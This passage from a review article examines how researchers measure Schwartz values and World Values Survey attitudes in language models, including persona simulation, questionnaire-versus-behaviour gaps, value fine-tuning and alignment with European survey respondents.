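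Gemma 2 9B was among the closest matches to the human map even though its scores did not follow the sine shape. This is probably because its scores still fell with distance, but less regularly.

The circle therefore comes partly from the researchers, who made the respondents differ by naming values from all around it, and partly from the models, which linked each named value to the others. No prompt included the information that someone who protects the environment probably also cares about justice. Rozen and colleagues say that the circle emerged "organically" and suggest that models have a deep, implicit understanding of human values. The models did make these links, but doing so may not require much understanding. The description "obeying all rules and laws" is close in wording to the portraits for that value and in meaning to those for its neighbours, so a model could reproduce much of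 the circle by giving high ratings to portraits that resemble the prompt.

The other prompts are a better test because they don't name a value. With written personas, GPT-4 matched the human map almost as well as with named values, and equally well at a temperature of 0.7. At that temperature, Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with demographic details (0.15) than with named values (0.17), and Gemma 2 9B reached 0.12 with only a title and surname. Some of the written personas hint at values. One, written by Gemini, describes a marketing manager who is passionate about her career, loves seeing friends and family, and is always up for a challenge. Names and hobbies reveal much less about values, so the Gemma results suggest that these models can connect values without being given one.

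But the results vary widely. Gemini's distance with names was 0.71 at temperature 0, and GPT-4's with demographic details rose from 0.53 to 0.74 at the higher temperature. Only prompts that named a value gave a good match for every model. Rozen and colleagues also tried presenting the portraits one at a time to the Llama models, which barely changed the results for those prompts but changed some others a lot. For example, the larger Llama's distance with names at temperature 0.7 rose from 0.44 to 0.69.

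### A circle without any respondents

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2026), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, recovered much of the same structure without having a model answer the questionnaire. They used language models to turn each PVQ-RR item into an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compared the nineteen values by how similar their items' embeddings were.

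This approach has difficulty producing negative correlations between opposing values. Sentences about wanting to be rich and wanting to protect nature express opposing values in Schwartz's theory, but their embeddings can still be similar because both are short statements about what matters to someone. Pellert and colleagues developed SQuID, a way of processing embeddings that produces negative correlations without retraining the embedding model on questionnaires. The resulting similarities between values explained 55% of the variance in the similarities from human data, a correlation of about 0.74. Maps of the values also resembled the map from the pooled data of 49 countries.

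This weakens the case for reading the circle as a sign that a model has values, or even that it is simulating someone who does. Much of the structure is already present in the questionnaire's wording, and any system that represents word meaning well can pick it up. The remaining 45% may reflect something more, such as facts about which goals people manage to combine in practice, or just imperfect embeddings. Rozen and colleagues' named-value maps appear to match the human map more closely than 55%, but the two figures can't be compared directly because one measures the positions of points on a map and the other measures similarities between pairs of values.

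The same doubt partly applies to people, who read the same sentences and might answer consistently just because of what the words mean. But for people, evidence from outside the questionnaire also supports the circle. In Schwartz's money-sharing experiment, students' choices correlated with their values in roughly the order the circle predicts.

Reproducing the circle is still useful evidence of how well a model simulates a person. A researcher who asks a model to answer as someone devoted to tradition needs the other eighteen scores to be plausible for such a person. Few people rate tradition, excitement and power equally highly, so a model that often produced such characters would be a poor simulator. The models did well on this test when the prompt named a value, but their results were uneven when it didn't.

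The comparison rescales both maps to the same size, so even a perfect match would not show whether the correlations are realistically strong. Libovický found that models' answers to World Values Survey questions were too strongly correlated with one another. Simulated people's PVQ answers could have the same problem, with each person holding one dominant value and all the others in line with it, and still form an excellent circle.

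These results don't show what a model values when nobody assigns it a character. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) distinguish *intrinsic* expression, which reflects what a model learned in training, from *prompted* expression, which explicit instructions bring out. They note that researchers had hardly studied whether the two work the same way inside a model. The circle in Rozen and colleagues' study is almost entirely a result about prompted expression.

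### Context, language and developer

Grgur Kovač and co-authors argued in 2023 that a language model's value profile does not stay stable when the subject changes. According to Rozen and colleagues, Kovač's group showed that context strongly affected the values ChatGPT expressed, and concluded that a language model can produce many sets of values and does not represent a single one.

In a 2024 follow-up, *Stick to your role!*, Kovač and colleagues gave the PVQ-40 to 21 models after simulated conversations on different topics and measured two kinds of stability. *Rank-order* stability is high if simulated people keep their positions relative to one another, so that the character who cares most about tradition after one conversation still does after another. *Ipsative* stability is high if one respondent keeps the same order of values across conversations. Didenko and colleagues report that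 rank-order stability ranged from 0.15 to 0.50 when the models played characters, and ipsative stability from 0.17 to 0.84 when they didn't.

In people, rank-order stability is 0.57 from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 from age 20 to 28. Even the most stable model scored lower than the children, although the children had two years to change their minds and the models had only a different conversation before the questionnaire. Ipsative stability varies too widely among models without a character for us to generalise about them. At 0.84, a model's order of values hardly depends on the topic, but at 0.17 we can learn very little from its profile in one conversation about its profile in the next.

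This instability complicates comparisons between developers. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave the PVQ-40 to ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek R1 to test whether a Chinese model has more collectivist values. He expected DeepSeek to rate self-transcendence higher than the other two and self-enhancement lower. The results supported only the prediction about self-enhancement.

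The size of that effect is very uncertain. In Segerer's analysis, the odds of a higher rating for self-enhancement portraits were multiplied by an extra factor of about 0.12 for DeepSeek, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.005 (near-total rejection) to 0.91 (a slight difference). Because the study included only one model from China, it can't separate the effect of Chinese training data from that of anything else the model's developer did differently.

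*Do AI Models Have Values?* (Zhang and Han, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. According to Didenko and colleagues, Zhang and Han gave the older Schwartz Value Survey to 30 models from ten developers and collected more than 50,000 observations. They tested all the models in English and six of them also in Chinese. If each observation is one rating, that is about 24 completed questionnaires for each model in each language, which is far better than a single run.

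Zhang and Han also found a correlation of 0.67 between contrasts in the survey scores and a *persona vector*, a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. This is more informative than another set of ratings because it links the answers to the model's internal activity. It doesn't show whether the same direction affects what the model does outside questionnaires.

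Other researchers use the older survey to check their own prompts. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), a study of whom models blame, gives models cultural personas and has them complete all 57 items to verify that they have adopted the intended culture. The items are scored on Schwartz's seven cultural orientations, such as hierarchy and harmony. This is a sensible check that the model has registered the instruction, but a model could pass it by reproducing the values researchers associate with a culture and still assign blame as it would without the persona.

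### What "like you" means for a model

Schwartz designed the portraits so that people would only have to compare what they want with what someone else wants. When a language model answers, the comparison also raises the question of whether the model can want what the person in the portrait wants.

When Segerer asked DeepSeek about wanting success and impressing others, it replied that as an AI it has no personal goals or ambitions and exists to assist users. Gemini also said it had no personal desire to impress anyone, but added that its developers and users judge its performance, which is somewhat similar, and chose "a little like me". The two models described themselves in nearly the same way, and their ratings differed because one took the question more literally. Segerer accepts that DeepSeek's low scores for self-enhancement may reflect how it presents its role as an AI rather than Chinese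 culture.

Reading the portraits literally affects the scores for some values far more than others. An assistant can truthfully say that helping people is important in its work, but it has no money, body, ancestors or social life. If it rejects the portraits that presuppose these things and accepts the rest, it will seem to care about others and have no interest in wealth or pleasure, which is also roughly the profile that most studies find.

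Centring makes the effect larger. Suppose a model gives a rating of 5 to 33 of the PVQ-RR's 57 portraits, including all the benevolence and universalism portraits. The other 24 portraits cover eight values, such as power, hedonism and personal security.

| Rating of the other 24 portraits | Average of all 57 | Benevolence, centred | Power, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ("a little like me") | 4.16 | 0.84 | −1.16 |
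| 1 ("not like me at all") | 3.32 | 1.68 | −2.32 |

The centred benevolence score doubles from 0.84 to 1.68, although the model rates every benevolence portrait the same in both cases. In the first row, the model's scores for benevolence and power are close to those of ordinary people. In the second, they are about as extreme as those of the most extreme models in Rozen and colleagues' study. Centred scores alone can't show whether those models took the portraits literally, and the prompts told them to answer as a person, which is a reason to doubt that they did.

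Centring also removes any general tendency to agree. In Segerer's study, which did not centre the scores, ChatGPT gave higher average ratings than Gemini and DeepSeek for all four groups of values. When people differ in this way, researchers usually attribute it to habits in using the scale, though Borg and Bardi found signs that it means more than that. In a chatbot, a tendency to say it resembles almost every person described could be an important characteristic, since developers train chatbots partly on whether users like their answers.

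Changing the question avoids some of these problems but creates others. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues asked about the personality that the developers intended. A model can answer that without claiming to want anything, but its answer then describes the developers' intentions. A persona prompt gives the model a body and a social life to answer from, but these belong to the character. The Schwartz Value Survey doesn't ask for a comparison with another person, but it still assumes that the respondent has a life, because it asks how important each value is as a guiding principle in that life.

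Researchers could at least publish the average rating next to the centred scores, with any reasons included in the model's answers. Readers could then see whether a low score for power came with a rejection of domination or a statement that the model has no money.

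## Whether questionnaire answers predict what models write and choose

We would expect someone who rates the PVQ's portraits of caring people as "very much like me" to behave a little more caringly than other people. To test for the same link in a language model, researchers need examples of what it writes or chooses, and must decide which values those examples express.

### Tying everyday replies to values

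Researchers usually have annotators or another model label the values in a text. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, argue that such labels reflect the annotators' own assumptions. They instead linked replies to values by looking at the values of the people who agreed with each reply.

They collected 104 queries, some from conversations with chatbots and others from the advice column Dear Abby and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each, 520 in total. Then 681 people filled in the PVQ-21 and rated how similar replies were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each reply. A reply counts as a security reply, for example, if the rank correlation between people's security scores and their ratings of the reply is at least 0.3.

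When Han and colleagues applied this method to samples from two existing datasets, only 5% of the items in one and 10% in the other matched their original labels. The labels may be wrong, or they may measure something different from this method, since a reply can appeal to people who value security without mentioning safety.

The new tags are noisy too. With 46 raters, a correlation of 0.3 or more occurs by chance about 2% of the time. Across 5,200 combinations of reply and value, we should therefore expect roughly 110 of the 286 that reached 0.3 to be false tags.

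Han and colleagues had 44 models rate the replies in the same way as the human participants. Most models favoured benevolence, security and self-direction, and scored low on power, achievement and tradition. These ratings are still self-reports, because the models were judging replies written by GPT-4o. The ratings looked reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.76 and 0.96, but alpha also rises when some models agree with everything more than others do. Didenko and colleagues cite Meyer and co-authors, who gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models and found that response habits of this kind explained 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% for people.

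### Questionnaire profiles and likely replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used the same replies for a measure closer to what models write. For each of eight models, they ranked the ten values twice, once from the model's PVQ answers and once from how likely the model was to produce the replies tagged with each value. The method requires the probability of every token, so they tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

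The log-probability of a reply *r* to a scenario *s* is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A value's score is the average over its replies within each scenario, and then over scenarios:

score(*c*) = (1 / |*S*ᶜ|) Σₛ (1 / |*R*ᶜₛ|) Σᵣ log *P*(*r* | *s*)

Here *S*ᶜ is the set of scenarios with at least one reply tagged with value *c*, and *R*ᶜₛ is the set of replies in scenario *s* tagged with *c*. The table shows the rank correlations between the resulting profiles.

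| Model | PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | PVQ-40 and replies | PVQ-21 and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.85 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

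The two versions of the PVQ agree fairly well, which is expected because they share a format and much of their wording. Neither predicts well which replies a model is likely to write. The figures for single models are imprecise, because with only ten values a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. But the difference between the averages is too large to be due to chance.

Low agreement would be unsurprising if even people's PVQ answers were unrelated to how they rated the replies. To check this, Song and colleagues split the human participants into five groups. They used four groups to tag the replies with values and tested the tags on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every group. People gave higher ratings to replies whose tags matched their own questionnaire profiles, a result very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.001). The tags are therefore informative,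 though noisy.

But this check compares one human self-report with another, and the participants were not asked to write advice. Predicting the probability of a text from a model's PVQ answers is harder, because that probability depends on much besides values.

Length is one example, because every extra token lowers the total. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.5, a 60-token reply scores about −42 and a 100-token reply about −69. A value whose replies happen to be short will then rank high in every model. Power ranked higher and hedonism lower than on the PVQ-40 in all eight models, which suggests that something about the replies was partly responsible. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average per token, and the two PVQ versions still agreed with each other significantly more than with the replies. Neither the total nor the average removes differences between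 scenarios. Some questions have more predictable replies than others, and different values appear in different scenarios. Subtracting each scenario's average before comparing values would be a fairer test.

The models also did not write the five fixed replies to each scenario, which came from GPT-4o. Song and colleagues sampled ten replies to each scenario from each model and ranked them by probability together with the fixed ones. The most probable fixed reply typically came fourth out of 15. If GPT-4o's replies were as probable as the models' own, the best of the five would typically come second, so the fixed replies are plausible but somewhat unlike what the models would write. The method gives a model a value profile even if the model would never offer any of the advice in those replies. Song and colleagues accept this limit and place their measure between a questionnaire and free writing.

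### Whether the portraits give the value away

PVQ scores look coherent because models give similar ratings to portraits of the same value. In Song and colleagues' data, the value a portrait measures explains 53% of the variance in a model's PVQ-40 ratings, compared with 23% for random grouping. For the probabilities that models assign to replies, the value a reply is tagged with explains about 4% of the variance, the same as random grouping. It explains 8.4% of the variance in human ratings of the same replies, compared with 2.3% by chance, so poor tagging can't fully explain the models' result.

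Song and colleagues suspect that models recognise what each portrait is measuring and answer accordingly. They asked seven of the models whether a given item measures a given value, and scored the answers with F1, which is 1 when there are no missed or false matches and lower otherwise. The average was 0.69 for the PVQ-40 and 0.09 for the replies. The PVQ-40 score is good evidence that models can recognise what the portraits measure. The score for replies is harder to interpret, because a reply's tag depends on who agrees with it, and people might not be able to guess that from the text either.

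Song and colleagues ran a more direct test by rewriting all 40 portraits, and the 44 items of a personality questionnaire, to make it less obvious what each one measured. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. If models had been relying on the wording, their ratings of items for the same construct should have become less consistent.

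On the personality questionnaire this happened in all eight models, and the variance explained halved from 49% to 24%. On the PVQ-40 it happened in five of the eight, and the variance explained fell only from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be chance (*p* = 0.078). The PVQ test was weak because the rewriting hardly hid the values from the models, whose F1 score for identifying them fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. The evidence for this explanation is strong for personality items but only suggestive for the PVQ.

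Comparing four models before and after *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, provides some further support. Tuning raised the variance explained from 42% to 61% on average with the original portraits, but made no difference with the rewritten ones. Tuning also changed the probabilities of the replies, but it did not raise or lower the same values there as on the PVQ-40. A developer who used the PVQ to monitor how training changed these models' advice would therefore have been misled.

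### Personas that change ratings but not replies

Song and colleagues also told seven models to answer as people of a given gender, age, political orientation or level of education. They used cosine similarity to compare each resulting change in a model's value profile with the corresponding group difference in the European Social Survey. A similarity of 1 means the change and the group difference have the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they have opposite directions.

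| Persona | PVQ-40 | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| University degree | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| No university degree | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Average | 0.60 | −0.03 |

Personas mostly moved the models' PVQ-40 answers in the right direction, but the changes were about three times as large as the real differences between groups. In the replies, the average similarity was close to zero. Song and colleagues conclude that questionnaires overstate how well models can play demographic roles.

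For gender, politics and education, however, the reply results for opposing groups are about equal in size but opposite in sign. Men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so a model whose replies change in the same way under both personas will match one group and contradict the other to about the same extent, as the table shows. The likely explanation is that any persona changes the probabilities in much the same way. Comparing the male persona with the female one, instead of comparing each with no persona, would remove this shared effect and might reveal a difference between them.

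Han and colleagues compared personas with each other, using GPT-4o's ratings of the replies. GPT-4o scored 0.51 points higher on conformity when playing a man than when playing a woman, while the real difference in the European Social Survey is 0.02. It scored 0.74 points higher on hedonism when playing a left-wing person than a right-wing one, compared with a real difference of 0.03. The differences between personas were large but bore little relation to how people differ.

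### Ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 configurations, each an open-weight model with fixed settings, on 5,144 situations from four collections: Value Portrait, AIRiskDilemmas (conflicts over the use of AI), DailyDilemmas (everyday decisions) and MoralChoice (short moral dilemmas). For the same situations, every configuration was asked to rate prewritten responses one at a time, choose between pairs of them in both orders, and write a short answer of its own. Each also received the PVQ-40 separately.

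To see whether ratings predict choices, the researchers gave each pair of responses 1 point if the model chose the one it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. They then subtracted 0.5 from the average, so zero means no relationship. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers for an estimate, mainly because most models without instruction tuning could not follow the answer format.

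All 17 estimates across the four collections were positive and statistically significant. Ten met every condition the researchers had set in advance. Since the other seven also passed on direction and significance, they must have failed because too many answers were missing. "Ten out of 17" is therefore a count of complete datasets, not a success rate of 59%.

The median for those ten models was 0.228. If there were no ties, this would mean that a model chose the response it had rated higher 73% of the time. If 30% of the pairs were tied, it would mean that the model did so in 83% of the remaining pairs. These models are fairly consistent about particular responses. But they rated the same responses they later chose between, so this result is no evidence that the PVQ's general portraits predict anything.

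A model can give different answers about the same situation when it rates responses, chooses between pairs of them and writes its own. In one case about a divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network. When it chose between pairs, it preferred a different response every time. Its own answer recommended hiring a divorce lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources.

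Chetvergov and colleagues also had models choose between their own earlier answer and the prewritten responses. All 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own answers, usually by a wide margin. This may reflect stable preferences, but the models' answers also included reasons, which many of the short prewritten responses lacked.

### How much the figure of 0.037 can show

In its key comparison for the PVQ-40, *STONIC* correlates each model's ranking of the ten values on the questionnaire with their ranking in the model's free answers. The median correlation was 0.037, which Didenko and colleagues cite as showing virtually no alignment between the two.

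The study can't support such a strong conclusion because it depends on a program that finds values in text. The main scorer first extracts passages that seem to express a value, and then a model called ValueLlama judges whether each passage supports or opposes each of the ten values. This scorer found no value in 47% of the free answers. The researchers looked at eight answers in which ValueLlama found no value but another scorer found a strong one, and all eight explicitly stated a value.

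The table compares the average rankings and shows how often the scorer detected each value. The averages cover different sets of models, 14 for the PVQ-40 and 34 for the free answers.

| Value | Rank on PVQ-40 | Rank in free answers | Answers in which the scorer detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 28% |
| Universalism | 2 | 9 | 5% |
| Benevolence | 3 | 1 | 16% |
| Hedonism | 4 | 8 | 7% |
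| Security | 5 | 2 | 17% |
| Stimulation | 6 | 6 | 10% |
| Achievement | 7 | 4 | 21% |
| Tradition | 8 | 7 | 8% |
| Conformity | 9 | 3 | 17% |
| Power | 10 | 10 | 7% |

The largest disagreement is over universalism. ValueLlama rarely detected it, but when it did, the answer nearly always supported the value. ValueLlama tended to miss explicit concern for the environment, which another classifier counted as universalism. When the researchers ran that classifier on the same extracted passages, universalism ranked first instead of ninth. However, that classifier detects only whether a value is present, not whether the text supports it.

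One such blind spot can greatly lower the correlation between two rankings. The two average rankings in the table correlate at 0.15. If universalism moved from ninth place to second in the free answers and the other values kept their order, the correlation would be 0.47.

Three annotators also labelled the values in 200 of the answers, though they agreed with each other only moderately. ValueLlama was only slightly better than chance at separating the values they found from those they didn't, scoring 0.585 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other classifier scored 0.784 on the same answers.

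The figure also comes from 14 of the 35 configurations, with individual correlations ranging from −0.18 to 0.46. The ranking of values in free answers depends on the situations. Security came first in AIRiskDilemmas and MoralChoice, conformity in DailyDilemmas, and benevolence in Value Portrait. The PVQ-40 clearly doesn't closely predict what these models write across the four collections, but a better scorer might well show a moderate relationship.

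### From stated values to actions

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanu Mitra compared models' stated inclinations with their value-related actions to see whether the two match. Song and colleagues list this among the studies whose behavioural tasks lack realistic items with an independently validated link to the values.

Didenko and colleagues cite two other studies that found low correlations. Shen and co-authors (apparently a different Shen) found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 between the weight a model gives a value and its own ratings of the corresponding actions, with some not significant or negative. Kovač's group found correlations below 0.3 between the values models expressed and their behaviour in a donation task. Human values don't strongly predict single acts either. In Schwartz's money-sharing experiment, the highest correlation between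 a value and cooperation was 0.38.

Researchers can also test the link by training a model to change its ratings and seeing whether its behaviour also changes. Nie, Mai and colleagues did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025). Rather than use PVQ items, they wrote 594 short descriptions of the ten Schwartz values in everyday life and recorded how each model rated them from 1 to 6. To weaken one value, they fine-tuned the model to rate that value's descriptions 1 and keep its usual ratings for the other nine values.

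The training was effective for descriptions that were not in the training data. Ratings of the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, and ratings of the other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

The researchers then had the models judge personal conflicts from Reddit. In one, someone who has recently got out of debt refuses to lend a close friend a large sum. A model that cares about financial security should side with the person who refused, and training against security should make it less likely to. Nie and colleagues calculated the change in the probabilities of the three possible verdicts (at fault, not at fault and neutral):

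gain = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ (*p*ᵢ after − *p*ᵢ before)

The weight *w* is 1 for the verdict that fits low commitment to the value, −1 for the verdict that fits high commitment, and 0.5 for the remaining verdict. "Before" refers to a copy of the model trained on the same prompts with its ratings unchanged. A shift of 10 percentage points from the high-commitment verdict to the low-commitment one gives a gain of 20%.

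The average gain was 5.1% for Falcon 3, 10.6% for Llama 3.1 and 18.5% for Qwen 3. Self-direction, achievement, security, benevolence and universalism had significant gains in all three models. Training only on ratings therefore changed verdicts in a different format, which is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be. However, the gain for each value covers only posts about that value, so it can't by itself rule out that the training made a model harsher or more lenient in general.

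Conformity was the exception, as its ratings fell as intended but the verdicts moved slightly the wrong way in every model. Nie and colleagues found that three quarters of the conformity descriptions used words of restraint such as "follow" and "obey", while descriptions of most other values used words of action such as "choose" and "pursue". When they rewrote the conformity descriptions in more active language, the gain became positive in all three models. Rewriting the universalism descriptions in more restrained language turned Qwen's gain of 14.6% into a loss of 11.8%.

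So the effect on behaviour depended heavily on wording that was meant to leave the value unchanged. The models may have learned something about the style of the descriptions as well as, or instead of, the value.

Nie and colleagues also tested three of the models on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games in which the player earns points by reaching goals. Training against achievement lowered all three models' game scores. Training against power had mixed effects, perhaps because the descriptions of power covered legitimate authority and reputation, while the games' measures of power include harmful ways of getting it.

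### Behaviour on the World Values Survey's axes

There is less evidence for the World Values Survey. GYROval, the test by Didenko and colleagues, measures models' choices on two axes related to the survey, but includes no survey answers to compare them with. One axis runs from obedient to emancipative values and uses the four parts of Welzel's index. The other runs from sacred to secular values. The test has 224 scenarios, each with two legitimate courses of action, and a model's score is the share of scenarios in which it picks the emancipative or secular option.

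The researchers varied the topic of the scenarios and the model's role. Across twenty models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average score was 0.80 when the model judged someone else's behaviour, 0.67 when it gave advice, 0.62 when it chose on a person's behalf and 0.57 when it acted as an agent, a range of more than a fifth of the scale. Questions about whether divorce or abortion can be justified are most like the judging role, so the answers may make a model look more emancipative than it is when it acts for a user.

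Didenko and colleagues argue that the order of the models is more stable than their scores. The table shows the average rank correlation between conditions, with the maximum possible under perfect stability in brackets. This maximum is below 1 for topics and roles because each has its own scenarios.

| What changed | Obedient to emancipative | Sacred to secular |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |
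| Language (English or Russian) | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Topic | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) |
| Role | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |

All of these are better than chance, but a correlation of 0.35 between roles is weak support for a stable ranking on the secular axis. GPT-OSS 120B ranked fourth in one role and eighteenth in another. Models at the extremes held steadier ranks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 coming first or second in every role on both axes.

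Some of the stability may come from the order of the options, which was the same for every model. The emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers' word-based check could identify it, so a model that tends to pick the second option would score high under all conditions. Didenko and colleagues found no substantial order effect in a pilot, but they did not record its size or which models it covered. In *STONIC*, the order of the options affected the choices of all 18 configurations with enough data to test.

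Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, make a more direct comparison. They gave three small models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, questions based on the cultural map's ten indicators and 600 scenarios about the same topics. In one scenario about the importance of religion, the model decides whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The two options are labelled A and B, and the score is the probability of the letter for the secular or self-expressive option, as a share of the combined probability of both letters. Unlike GYROval, this test assigned the letters at random.

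In the scenarios, all three models were further towards secular and self-expression values than when they answered the questions directly. This is partly because the direct answers were poor. Llama refused 10% to 30% of the questions, depending on the prompt, and 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. The size of the gap is hard to interpret, though, because Dang and colleagues converted probabilities to the survey's scales, so a model that gives a 95% probability to a mildly secular choice will appear near the secular extreme. Three models are also too few to establish whether those with more secular answers make more secular choices.

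The scenarios don't always measure the same thing as the survey questions. For example, a devout member of a minority religion might welcome elective holidays, so that choice doesn't necessarily show how religious someone is. Dang and colleagues tested the match with 65 people in Vietnam, who answered both the survey questions and the corresponding scenarios. For six of the ten topics, people's answers were significantly related to their choices in at least one test. The sample may have been too small to detect a link for the other four. Until a larger study tests those topics, a mismatch between a model's answers and its choices on them could be due to a fault in the scenarios.

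## Whether human answers can serve as ground truth

Whether human answers can serve as ground truth depends on whether we are asking what a model values, how well it imitates a population, or what it ought to value. If a market researcher wants the model to predict how Egyptians will fill in a questionnaire, the Egyptians' answers are the correct ones, even if the model's answers are only weakly linked to its choices. A weak link is a problem, though, for anyone who wants to know the model's own values.

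### Survey answers as a target for imitation

If a model predicts that 97% of Egyptians will choose 10 on the God question and a survey finds 96.8%, the model was right, assuming the survey is accurate. Checking the prediction doesn't require deciding whether the model has values, or whether the question measures the same thing in people and in software, because the prediction and the result are both about people's answers.

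A model may predict survey answers correctly only because it has seen the results. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, warn that current models have very likely memorised the World Values Survey's questions and findings. Memorisation is harmless if a user only wants to look up Egyptian opinion, but it makes success on the survey weak evidence that a model could predict answers to a new question. Wightman and colleagues used the European Social Survey instead, which solves only part of the problem because its results are also public. A better test would use answers people gave after the model's training ended.

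Researchers also have to choose which feature of the human answers a model should match. Suppose 100 people rate how justifiable abortion is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Forty-eight choose 1, forty-eight choose 10, two choose 5 and two choose 6, so the mean is 5.5.

| Model's answer | Distance from the mean | People who gave the same answer | Average distance from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 48 | 4.50 |
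| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.34 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 48 | 4.50 |

A model that answers 5 is very close to the mean but gives the same answer as only 2% of people. Comparing the model with individuals instead of the mean doesn't help much, because it is still slightly closer to them on average than a model that gives the same answer as nearly half the country.

To imitate this population, a model would have to answer 1 (abortion is never justifiable) in about half of its runs and 10 (always justifiable) in the other half. We want that split from a simulated sample, but it would be bizarre for an assistant speaking for itself to give different users opposite answers.

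### Which people a model resembles

Wightman and colleagues compared ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, who had answered the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. The questions covered trust, climate change, gay rights and gender equality, and included the PVQ-21. Each model answered every question 20 times in English, and the researchers kept its most common answer. They then calculated how well each person's answer to a question agreed with the model's:

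alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / (number of answers on the scale)

A person's overall score is the average over the 45 questions that every model answered. Averaged across all respondents, the models' scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large scored highest, and Wightman and colleagues note that both tend to choose the middle of the scale. A middle answer is never very far from anyone's, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model shares many people's opinions.

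The differences between groups are more informative. The table gives some of them, averaged over the ten models.

| Groups compared (higher alignment first) | Difference in alignment |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria, the highest and lowest countries | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

The models' answers were also closer to the answers of more educated people, especially those with doctorates. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is about one point on an 11-point scale.

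A person's country alone explained 7.3% of the variance in alignment for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. Fifteen personal characteristics, including education, income and religion, together explained about as much as country, or less. Country and personal characteristics combined explained between 28% and 43%, so most of the variation was between people whom the researchers' categories did not distinguish. A model's answers can therefore be close to the Swedish average but far from those of many individual Swedes.

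Wightman and colleagues tested whether countries differ only because some have more graduates or more religious people. They reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of people, and the differences hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.032 to 0.029.

On the PVQ-21 alone, country mattered much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, both in absolute terms and relative to personal characteristics. This makes sense because opinions about the European Union or adoption by gay couples depend on national politics, while the portraits describe general goals. The choice of questions therefore affects which people seem badly represented. Adjusting a model country by country would do less to reduce disparities in Schwartz's values than disparities in political attitudes.

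These results probably understate some of the gaps, because the researchers left out eight questions that at least one model always refused to answer, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. Part of the religious gap may come from the remaining questions about gender equality and gay rights, on which the models that answer mostly favour equal rights. Whether a developer should try to close that part of the gap is a moral question.

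### When people doubt their own answers

Using one person's own questionnaire answers as ground truth avoids sampling errors, but other errors still arise. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties chatted with a companion bot for about a month and filled in the PVQ-RR. A language model then answered all 57 items on each person's behalf, using only the chats.

The model's value scores correlated at about 0.58 with people's own. The two matched exactly in 30% of cases and to within one point in 64%. For single ratings on a six-point scale, two people answering at random would match exactly 17% of the time and to within one point 44% of the time. The model therefore picked up some information about people's values from the chats, but it tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition.

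Each participant also saw two unlabelled charts, one drawn from their own answers and one from the model's, and chose the one that represented their values better. Fifteen chose their own and five the model's. If the two kinds of chart were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

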